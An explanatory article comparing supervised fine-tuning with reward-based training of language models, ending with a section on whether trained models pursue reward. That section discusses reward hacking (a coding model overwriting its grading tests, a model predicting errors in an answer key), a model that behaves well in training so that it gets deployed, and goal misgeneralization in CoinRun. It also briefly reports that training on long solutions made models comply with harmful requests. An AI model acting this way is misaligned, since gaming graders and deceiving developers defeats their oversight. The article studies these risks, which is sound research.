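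The explicit model computes its reward from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which is similar for two responses with the same meaning. The implicit reward instead sums the log-probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of one wording of an agreement can lower the probability of another, so a label on one wording may move the reward of its paraphrase in the opposite direction. Flipping that label could therefore have the reverse of its intended effect on the paraphrase.

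Razin and colleagues tested another explanation, that an implicit reward model does worse than an explicit one because it has to learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit models ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit ones, but generated no correct cycles. A policy's implicit reward can therefore rank responses well even when the policy almost never produces the good ones.

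Explicit reward models were again more accurate on paraphrased and translated responses with ordinary chat data and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well or better. The method that ranks responses more accurately also doesn't necessarily train the better policy. In the original DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for a policy trained by PPO on an explicit reward model.

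## Why do supervised and reward-based training still give different models?

A fine-tuned model and a reward-trained one that start from the same weights can differ only if their training used different triples of state, action and coefficient, or different optimiser settings. The two methods usually differ in several of these at once. Experiments that separate these factors suggest that the source of the data matters most, particularly whether the model being trained wrote it.

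### States that demonstrations leave out

Demonstrators rarely make the learner's mistakes, so a fine-tuning set has few examples of what to do after one. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes how errors compound as a result, because one mistake can take the learner to situations unlike any in the demonstrations. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers. It will be off course for an average of 0.5 steps in a 10-step episode and 37 in a 100-step episode. If it recovered immediately, the averages would be 0.1 and 1. The paper's remedy, DAgger, runs the learner, asks the expert for the right action in each state the learner reached, and adds the answers to the training set. This changes which states the learner trains on but keeps the coefficients at 1.

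The remedy works only where recovery is possible. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case the loss grows with the square of the episode length, even if the learner can question the expert as it goes. But long episodes don't always make imitation hard. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) considers a deterministic expert and a learner that minimises the usual log loss on $n$ demonstrations. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

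$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}\big)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far the learner's whole trajectories differ from the expert's, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. Episode length doesn't appear directly. It can return through $|\Pi|$, since a table with separate entries for every step allows more policies as episodes lengthen, but a network that reuses its weights at every step avoids this.

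Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that learning to recover from mistakes explains much of the difference for language models that can't backtrack. If the arithmetic model writes "41" and stops, it has no chance to recover. A reasoning model can write "that's wrong" and start again, and reward-based training includes the states after a mistake whenever the model reaches them.

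### Actions the policy never tries

Reward-based training can reinforce only responses that the policy samples. If the right response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the trainer samples eight responses per visit to the prompt, the first success takes an average of 1,250 visits. Supervised training on a demonstration of that response raises its probability at the first visit.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a related example. The model writes its reasoning and then receives a reward equal to $p$, its probability of giving the reference answer. If $p$ is almost zero, the model learns almost nothing. With $\log p$ as the reward, the gradient includes an ordinary supervised term for the reference answer, $\nabla\log p$, which does not vanish. With $p$ as the reward, the corresponding term is $p\,\nabla\log p$, which shrinks as $p$ approaches zero.

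Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* when they trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game by reward alone. The model's replies were so long and unstructured that the scoring program could not extract an answer from them, and every run failed. Reinforcement learning worked after some fine-tuning had taught the model the format.

### Coefficients that fade, and coefficients below zero

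Suppose a prompt has two right answers, A and B, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Every response earns a reward of 1, so all the advantages are zero and reward-based training doesn't change the policy on average. If the demonstrations all show B, the supervised step is −0.75 on A's logit and +0.75 on B's, and training continues until the policy always writes B. Reward-based updates fade once the policy's responses earn equal rewards, even if the policy doesn't yet reproduce the demonstrations, as it must before supervised updates fade. The extra supervised updates don't increase the reward, but they change weights that the network also uses for other prompts.

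Negative coefficients only sometimes make the two kinds of training differ. Swamy and colleagues examine a linear version of SPIN, a method that raises the log-probability of demonstrations and lowers that of the model's own samples. They prove that its average update equals that of ordinary fine-tuning. All the samples have the same negative coefficient, so their contributions cancel on average, as a constant baseline's would in policy-gradient training. Negative coefficients change the average update only if the coefficients differ between the policy's actions.

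### Does reward-based training generalise better?

In Chu and colleagues' card game, GeneralPoints, the model must combine the values of four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In their other task, V-IRL, the model navigates streets using directions such as "north" in training and "left" in the test. The prompt always includes the rule. After an initial round of fine-tuning, the researchers gave the model either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computing. They also tested changes in appearance, such as red suits instead of black.

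| Change in the test | Start | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Directions, text (accuracy per step) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Directions, images (accuracy per step) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Fine-tuning lowered all six scores, and reinforcement learning raised them. Part of the gain came from states that follow a mistake, because reinforcement learning let the model try again with its earlier answers and a checker's feedback in the prompt. On the text version of the card game under the new rule, the model's score rose by 5.99 points with ten attempts but only 0.48 with one attempt and the same computing budget. Reinforcement learning also could not repair a checkpoint that had overfit to the training rule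 after excessive fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning does damage partly because the same weights handle every prompt. Every training prompt contained the same rule, so the model could ignore the rule's text without increasing its loss, and each update could strengthen its tendency to count a king as 10. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute much of the failure to such fixed prompts. When they varied the instructions during training, fine-tuned models performed well on new ones. When the training data also included worked reasoning, the models matched or beat reinforcement learning on the researchers' tests, which included harder problems. But fixed prompts can't be the whole explanation, since Chu and colleagues also used a single rule for reinforcement learning.

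The length of training and the quality of the demonstrations matter too. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions from a stronger model. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics, but its other skills had improved little or got worse. After eight passes, many of those skills exceeded their starting level. The table compares the final results with those for other training data.

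| Training data | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long, checked solutions | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Long solutions to a number game | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
| NuminaMath solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |

The loss function is the same in every trained row, so these differences come from the data. The number game, Countdown, contains little mathematics, and Ren and colleagues think the model learned general procedures from it, such as checking and backtracking. The training schedule also had a large effect. With 640 updates of equal size, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave a science score of 59.9, compared with 46.8 for one pass over 20,000. Weaker models often wrote longer answers without improving much. Training on long solutions also made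 models more likely to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the purpose was educational. These experiments show that fine-tuning can generalise widely, but they don't include a reward-trained model for comparison.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) directly compares supervised and reward-based training by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and testing it on twelve other reasoning tasks. GRPO, the reward-based method, raised the model's average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did about as well as GRPO in mathematics but worse on the other tasks.

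However, GRPO had used eight responses per problem. When fine-tuning used as many correct responses as GRPO, about 39,000, it came close to GRPO on the other tasks. When the researchers also added about 98,000 wrong responses to match GRPO's total, fine-tuning did as well as GRPO or better. Fine-tuning gave those wrong responses a coefficient of +1, whereas GRPO would have given them a negative coefficient, or zero if the whole group was wrong. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong responses still contain useful steps. They also found that larger datasets covered more of the rare solution methods.

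The source of the responses also mattered. With one solution per problem, training on responses from the GRPO-trained model gave better results on the other tasks than training on responses from the stronger Qwen3-14B. With the full number of responses, fine-tuning on a mixture of 90% from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B did better than GRPO itself. Most of that mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning alone could have found the same behaviour. Some of the gap between the sources may also come from answer format, since the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, far worse than guessing on a test with up to ten options per question.

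### Forgetting

Training on a new task can erase old skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared this loss under supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, a reward-based method they used without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Both methods used the same prompts, and the researchers tried dozens of settings to find each method's best trade-off between new and old skills. GRPO improved performance on the new task while scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning made similar gains only with a loss of old skills, which was largest when the new task was mathematics.

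"When Editing Training Labels Is the Same as Changing the Reward" attributes the difference to how far each method moves the policy. Suppose the original policy gives two right answers, A and B, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong answer 0.6. Of all the policies that are always right, the one closest to the original in KL divergence gives A 0.75 and B 0.25, at a divergence of 0.92. A policy that copies demonstrations of B alone is also always right, but its divergence is 2.30.

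Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea by training a small network to label images of even digits with any even digit and images of odd digits with any odd digit, then measuring how much it had forgotten about images of clothing. The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods, and for 71% in the language-model experiments. When the researchers chose the correct labels that required the smallest divergence, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on a reward-trained model's outputs gave the same trade-off between new-task performance and forgetting as reinforcement learning.

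They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradients lead to the closest policy that is always right. But the proof uses a procedure that alternates between filtering the policy's samples and fully refitting the policy. In the example, this gives A a probability of 0.75 and B 0.25 in a single round. With ordinary policy-gradient steps on separate logits, A's logit grows faster because the policy samples A more often. By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, A has a probability of about 0.95 and B about 0.04. Eventually A's probability approaches 1, and the divergence from the starting policy approaches 1.20. The result is still much closer to the starting policy than a policy that copies B, but it is not the closest policy that is always right.

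To find out which feature of reinforcement learning prevents forgetting, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry questions.

| | No negative coefficients | Negative coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed outside data | Fine-tuning | SimPO, a preference method |
| Fresh samples from the current policy | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |

REINFORCE preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, and SimPO caused roughly as much forgetting as fine-tuning, so the benefit came from fresh samples, not negative coefficients. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, REINFORCE is supervised training on the current model's correct answers.

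Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with larger models and different tasks. They fine-tuned on correct responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table lists the change in accuracy on the target task, then the average change on other tasks.

| Target task | Fine-tuning | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2, −27.8 | +17.8, −7.7 | +18.4, −3.4 |
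| General knowledge | +11.1, −38.5 | +8.6, +0.1 | +14.6, +0.2 |
| Arithmetic game | +25.5, −36.4 | +7.5, +0.8 | +60.4, +0.5 |

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on their own correct responses, sampled before training, and the models still forgot a great deal. When the researchers sampled new responses at the start of every pass, the models forgot little or nothing, and the target score matched or beat that of ordinary fine-tuning. So reward-based training largely loses its advantage in forgetting when the supervised data come from the model and are updated as it changes. In a related approach, *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) keeps the supervised loss but uses sampling to make outside data more like the model's own.

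One method can still learn more than another when both use fresh samples. On the arithmetic game, GRPO gained 60.4 points and REINFORCE gained 7.5. This comparison doesn't show whether the difference comes from GRPO's baseline or from its rescaling of rewards.

Chen and colleagues also found that the link between KL divergence and forgetting didn't always hold in their experiments, so the benefit of fresh samples is better established than the explanation for it. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth also reduced forgetting in fine-tuning on the model's initial samples, but the model then fell short on the target task, even with more passes over the data. Shenfeld and colleagues traced reports that reinforcement learning, unlike supervised fine-tuning, changes only a few weights to the use of 16-bit numbers, which caused many small updates to be lost to rounding. With 32-bit numbers, the same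 training changed weights throughout the network and gave the same performance.

### When checking is easier than writing

Fresh samples also help in preference training, which is puzzling because sampling from a policy adds no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove that training a policy directly on preferences has the same optimum as training it through a reward model, if the policy and the reward model can represent the same reward functions. They compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using the same starting model, preference data and optimiser. The direct method was ordinary DPO. For the other, they trained a reward model, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and applied DPO to the summaries the reward model ranked highest and lowest.

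Training through the reward model won more comparisons than DPO, with GPT-4o as the judge, and could improve a policy that DPO had already trained on the same data. Running ordinary DPO for longer didn't close the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the sampled summaries barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples simply make the optimisation easier.

Swamy and colleagues propose that a rule for judging summaries is often simpler than a policy for writing them, and so takes fewer examples to learn. In their maze analogy, a reward model only has to recognise paths that reach the goal without crossing a wall, while a policy has to pick the right direction from every square. Once the reward model has learned the rule, it can score sampled summaries to produce many new training triples for the policy.

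If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. In one test the summaries had only two words, and the second route improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. In another, where the reward was ROUGE-L, the second route gave no improvement. ROUGE-L measures the overlap with a particular human-written summary, so a judge would have to know that summary, and a policy that knew it could write it.

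Both results fit the prediction, but two-word summaries may also leave less room for improvement, and the evidence comes from one task and one family of models. Razin and colleagues' result on Hamiltonian cycles also complicates the account, because even a policy's implicit reward was easier to learn in that task than writing good answers.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation lies between supervised and reward-based training. The student writes a response, as in reinforcement learning, and a teacher model then scores each token by how likely the teacher was to write it. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have reported using this or closely related methods.

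At one position, with the preceding text fixed, let $\pi$ be the student's probabilities and $\pi_T$ the teacher's. The trainer minimises the KL divergence

$$D=\sum_v\pi(v)\log\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_T(v)}.$$

By the product rule,

$$\nabla D=\sum_v\nabla\pi(v)\,\log\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_T(v)}+\sum_v\pi(v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v).$$

The second sum is the gradient of the total probability and is therefore zero, as in the baseline proof. Writing $\nabla\pi$ as $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ in the first sum, and changing the sign because the trainer wants $D$ to fall, gives

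$$-\nabla D=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi(v)}\;\nabla\log\pi(v)\Big].$$

This is a policy gradient in which the reward for each token is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) derives it the same way. Some papers have an extra 1 in the coefficient, which doesn't change the average gradient.

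*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) gives the average push on each logit. For on-policy distillation it is $\pi(v)\,[\log(\pi_T(v)/\pi(v))+D]$. For supervised distillation, which trains on the teacher's choices, it is $\pi_T(v)-\pi(v)$. In the arithmetic example, with a teacher that usually works through the sum:

| Opening | Student | Teacher | Log-ratio | On-policy push | Supervised push |
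|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.5 | 0.10 | −1.61 | −0.42 | −0.40 |
| Work | 0.3 | 0.85 | +1.04 | +0.54 | +0.55 |
| Decline | 0.2 | 0.05 | −1.39 | −0.12 | −0.15 |

The pushes are similar because the student already samples all three openings. If their probabilities were 0.799, 0.001 and 0.2, the supervised push towards working would be 0.85 and the on-policy push only 0.009. On-policy training is therefore slow to teach an action the student almost never samples, even with a good teacher.

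The log-ratio combines a fixed reward, $\log\pi_T$, with an entropy bonus of strength 1, as in the earlier construction of a reward for copying demonstrators. Because of the bonus, the log-ratio changes as the student learns. The coefficients shrink to zero as the student gets closer to matching the teacher.

The derivation ignores a token's effect on the text that follows. The exact gradient for a whole response multiplies each token's term by the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards, but trainers commonly use only the token's own log-ratio. The two versions have the same optimum if there is one teacher and the student can copy it perfectly, but they can differ with several teachers. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that the best compromise for whole responses weights each token by all its possible continuations, not just by the teachers' probabilities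 for that token.

In an early test, *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) used a teacher and a student of the same size. The fine-tuned teacher solved 20.5% of a set of school mathematics problems and the student solved 14.4%. After on-policy distillation, the student did better than both the teacher and students trained on fixed data. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports matching reinforcement learning on reasoning tests at a fraction of the cost, replicating a result from the developers of Qwen3.

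Other recent results are more mixed. *Distill Where You Fail* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher.

| Method | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 47.67 | 53.76 |
| GRPO | 51.57 | 60.03 |
| Both on every prompt | 51.37 | 64.55 |
| Distillation and demonstrations only where all the student's attempts fail | 55.39 | 67.11 |

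When every attempt at a prompt fails, the last method's only training signal comes from the teacher. It uses GRPO on all other prompts. In a separate test of distillation alone, training on about 2,000 of the 57,000 problems gave the best results. The student had failed all eight attempts at each of these problems, and the teacher had succeeded in all eight.

Han and colleagues attribute the poor results of simple combinations partly to most of distillation's coefficients being negative. The average log-ratio under the student's own probabilities is $-D$, so it is negative until the two models agree. In the arithmetic example it is −0.77. Subtracting this average as a baseline would centre the coefficients without changing the average update, so their sign alone can't explain a worse result.

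The quality of the teacher's scores is a more serious limit. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) finds that the scores become less reliable further into the student's responses. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a teacher with higher benchmark scores helps only if its way of reasoning is compatible with the student's and it has abilities that the student's earlier training did not cover. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues) finds that this direction of the KL divergence makes the student's responses less varied and gives unstable signals where the teacher is uncertain. The paper therefore adds the opposite direction, which supervised distillation uses.

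## Does the equivalence show that models do not pursue reward?

The equivalence can't show that models don't pursue reward. If a list of coefficients can produce a reward-seeking model, it will do so whether a reward function computed the list or a person wrote it. But training on a reward doesn't by itself show that a model pursues reward. Some writers on AI safety make this point when they reject the common description of reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward, likes it and learns how to get more. They argue that a reward is only a number that multiplies a gradient. The differences between fine-tuned and reward-trained models come largely from their data, and we can explain them without assuming that either model wants anything.

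### The argument in steps

1. In a policy-gradient update, the reward affects the weights only as a coefficient on the gradient of each recorded action's log-probability.
2. A person could write the same coefficients by hand for the same recorded states and actions.
3. Two networks with the same starting weights and optimiser, trained on the same triples, end up identical, including in any goals they have.
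4. The fact that a person wrote the coefficients does not show that the network wants reward.
5. So the fact that a reward function produced them does not show it either.

Step 2 needs a qualification for on-policy training, where the recorded actions come from the current policy, so the person can't write the list in advance. They would have to supply new coefficients after every update, which amounts to copying out the training log.

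With that qualification the argument is valid, but it does not rule out that models pursue reward. If the reward-trained network pursues reward, then so does the hand-labelled one, because they are the same network. To conclude that models do not pursue reward, one would also have to assume that no list of coefficients, from any source, ever produces a network that does, and the equivalence does not support that assumption. Given the equivalence, whether a network pursues reward depends on the pattern the coefficients follow, not on where they came from.

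### What its defenders claim

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The definition concerns choices, so such an agent need not represent reward explicitly. Turner argued that training would not usually produce a reward optimiser, and later limited the claim to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a learned model of the environment, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

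Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is processing rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens its responses to them. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot press it more often, but no earlier update has made that outcome attractive. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to make this clearer.

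The essay also claims that a reward function does not express how good outcomes are. Potential-based shaping supports this. In the arithmetic example, it gave a right answer a reward of −1 without changing the average update, even though right answers are not bad. The choice of reward still matters. Richard Ngo, in a reply to Turner, points out that rewarding a model for lying will tend to make it less honest, even if we can't predict exactly what it will learn.

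Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, makes the first claim with an analogy to dog breeding. Ringer finds reinforcement learning closer to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding those that do and killing the rest, than to the usual comparison of giving a dog a biscuit when it sits. This breeding produces a dog that sits on command, although no dog ever got a biscuit. Similarly, the training software computes the reward after the episode and uses it to change the weights, and the model never sees the reward.

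A model could learn to pursue reward, so Ringer goes too far in concluding that a learned goal will not be "get more reward". Some systems show the model its score, as in the card game where a checker's feedback appeared in the prompt. A model can also act on things it has never observed. A language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, so it may already represent that its answers will be graded, and updates can strengthen behaviour that depends on this. Turner's 2022 essay did not analyse pretrained models, and Turner has since accepted that their prior knowledge makes reward-seeking more likely than it had seemed. Ringer also concedes that training would favour a model with an internal goal that closely tracks the overseer's reward, and that such a model might deceive the overseer.

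Ngo draws a distinction that resolves much of the disagreement. The training *algorithm* is built to find policies with high reward. Whether the resulting *policy* chooses actions because they lead to reward is a separate question, and the objections below all concern it.

### One rule behind all the coefficients

Unlike a person writing coefficients by hand, who could choose any value for each example, a reward function applies one rule to all of them, so every update will favor a policy that tracks the rule. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes this objection in a reply to Turner, arguing that once a system understands the world well enough, choosing actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task.

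Suppose a program grades a model's answers to 1,000 arithmetic questions against an answer key with 20 mistakes. A model that always gives the true answer scores 980. A model that gives the answer it expects to be in the key scores 1,000 if it can predict the mistakes. The coefficients then favour this second model on exactly those 20 questions.

Turner replies that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, the same updates favour reaching red objects, but nobody predicts from this alone that the agent will love red. This answer is good when reward and task always coincide, but weaker when they differ, as they do on the 20 questions. In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden notes that a model trained on human ratings could almost always do slightly better by considering which answer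 the rater will like best.

The objection also applies to supervised training, though. If supervised targets copied from the faulty key replace the scores, the model that predicts the key still does better, because its loss is lower. Training with a consistent labeller favours models that track the labeller, whether the labels are rewards or target actions. Anyone who expects reward training to produce a model that works out what the grader will reward should also expect enough supervised training to produce one that works out what the labeller would write.

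The two methods differ in how much the model can affect its labels. If a coding model overwrites the tests that grade it and receives full marks, reward-based training reinforces the overwriting. A supervised dataset contains such an action only if a demonstrator took it. A model can learn to predict the source of its labels from either method, but training on its own actions can also teach it to influence that source.

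An agent has to try an action before training can reinforce it. Replies to Turner disagree about this, but the policy-gradient formula largely settles the dispute. Wei Dai imagines an agent that can see its reward, considers deliberately increasing it and decides not to. In his example, training would then favour a slightly modified agent that decides to do it. Quintin Pope objects that there is no gradient towards the alternative if the agent never tries it, and Matthew Gray replies that there is one.

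Let $p$ be the probability of the untried choice and $\delta$ the extra reward it would bring. If a single logit controls the choice, the average gradient on that logit is $p(1-p)\,\delta$. Gray is right that this is positive. But if $p$ is one in a million and $\delta=1$, the gradient is about a millionth, and the choice has only about a 10% chance of occurring even once in 100,000 attempts. Pope's description is therefore accurate for most runs of that length. The exception is when the same weights also affect common actions. If a habit of thinking about the grader already helps on ordinary questions, updates on those questions can strengthen the habit and may also make the rarer choice more likely.

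An agent might even keep $p$ low on purpose. Steven Byrnes suggests that an agent that already cares about the task and understands its own training could avoid situations where reward and task diverge, to keep them from changing its goals. This requires the agent to acquire the right goal before it understands its training, which is not guaranteed in a pretrained model.

### Systems that plan

Step 1 is false for some systems. A planning agent learns to predict the rewards of possible actions, then searches for the plan with the highest predicted total. Reward is more than a coefficient in this agent's past updates, because its estimates of future reward determine what it does next.

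In an example from the discussion of Turner's essay, an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, worth 1 point each, faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. Turner argues that a sufficiently reflective agent might stay out of the maze, since eating the blueberry would change it into an agent that seeks blueberries. Jacob Cannell replies that an agent able to predict how a reward would change it can also predict the reward, and that a planner such as EfficientZero would go for the blueberry. Cannell's reply seems right for a system built to maximise predicted reward. Turner likewise accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as planning to maximise reward, is a reward maximiser.

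A planner still pursues its *estimate* of the reward, which can be wrong. A Go program that searches through future moves partly avoids this problem, because a deep enough search reaches the end of the game and the actual result, but few real tasks allow such a search.

Supervised labels can build the same kind of system. If a person writes a score beside each recorded step, a network can learn to predict the scores, and a planner can search for the actions with the highest predicted score. A finished system is of this kind if it uses a prediction of the label when it acts. A language model trained with PPO or GRPO ordinarily doesn't, because the trainer's reward model plays no part after training, but a service that samples ten replies and returns the one a reward model ranks highest does. A network could still plan internally, which the training algorithm neither requires nor prevents.

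### Selection for high reward

Designers also compare finished models, discard the ones that score badly and release the best. Being selected for a high score doesn't imply that a model tries to score well. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things. Christiano replies that people do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it. The counterexample still holds, but it doesn't show how often selecting for something produces agents that try to achieve it. Designers select supervised models in the same way, by test loss or benchmark score.

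A more careful version of the objection is the *behavioural selection model*. It treats a network as a collection of patterns of computation, each of which gains influence in so far as the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. On this view, at least three kinds of model can earn full reward:

- one that seeks reward, or something closely tied to it;
- one that wants something else in the long run and behaves well in training so that its developers will deploy it;
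- one with a patchwork of narrow habits and motives that together cover every training task.

If all three would take the same actions in training, a reward function gives those actions the same coefficients. Which kind develops must then depend on other things, such as what the network had already learned, which patterns it can represent most simply and which take the fewest steps to compute. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that even a model in the first group could aim at a good evaluation result or its own continued use instead of reward. Developers could sometimes tell these apart by openly offering a high reward for harmful behaviour, which a model seeking reward would accept and one seeking deployment would refuse.

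Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give selection of this kind an exact form. Let $s$ score how strongly an output shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The new average of $s$ is the old average of $\omega s$, and $\omega$ itself averages 1 under the old policy, so

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s).$$

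Biologists know this as the Price equation. A trait spreads if the outputs that show it become more likely, whatever the reason. Suppose 40% of the arithmetic model's replies that open with "work" mention a grader, compared with 10% of its other replies, and that the mention makes no difference to the reward. One exponentially weighted update at $\beta=1$ raises the probability of "work" from 0.3 to 0.397. The share of all replies that mention a grader then rises from 19% to about 22%. The derivation doesn't use the reward, so a supervised step that changed the probabilities in the same way would spread the trait by the same amount.

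Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Following hints makes sense for a model that is bad at arithmetic, because a hint that is right half the time is twice as accurate as a random guess among four options. The equation tracked the change closely, but it measures which traits have spread and can't be used to predict which ones will be useful.

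*Physics of RL* analyzes when reward-seeking would become dominant. In its mathematical toy model, each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about the reward or doesn't, and the AI being trained can become equally good at the task either way. Reasoning about the reward starts out rare but carries over from one environment to another. If it gives an initial advantage and transfers at least as well as task-specific skill, adding more varied environments eventually makes it dominant. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes.

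The argument depends mostly on the transfer assumption. One reader of the post noted that arithmetic also carries over between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so broad training favours many kinds of general skill. The toy model also leaves out any disadvantage of thinking about the grader. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring such pressures in real training runs. Direct evidence is mixed so far. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in an open model.

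The starting network matters even when the labels are identical. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints from the earlier training of one 7-billion-parameter model on the same responses with the same random rewards. The two checkpoints responded differently to this training over 16 paired runs of 500 updates each. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect that would produce such differences, in which the strategies a model happens to try first become more likely and so get more of the later training.

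### Two reward functions, one network

Even if we knew that a trained model pursued whatever its reward function measured, the labels might not determine what that was.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent scored 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

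*CoinRun* (2023) gives two reward functions, one that rewards first touching the coin and one that rewards first reaching the right-hand end. In the training levels, both give reward at the same moment on every trajectory, so they give every action the same coefficient. With the same starting weights and random numbers, they train the same network. It makes no sense to ask which one the agent "really" learned from, because they never differed in training. Ringer likewise says that the updates selected for both "move towards the coin" and "always move right".

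Supervised labels also fail to distinguish between goals. In every training level, an expert player who wants the coin presses the same buttons as one who wants to reach the wall.

The problem can be hard to see from test scores without a baseline. In *CoinRun*, an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may only reflect skill at staying alive and not getting stuck.

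The remedy is to include trajectories on which the two reward functions disagree. For example, an agent that reaches the wall without the coin earns 10 points under one and nothing under the other. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent's behaviour by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins at different positions in only the rightmost fifth of the level still found coins placed anywhere.

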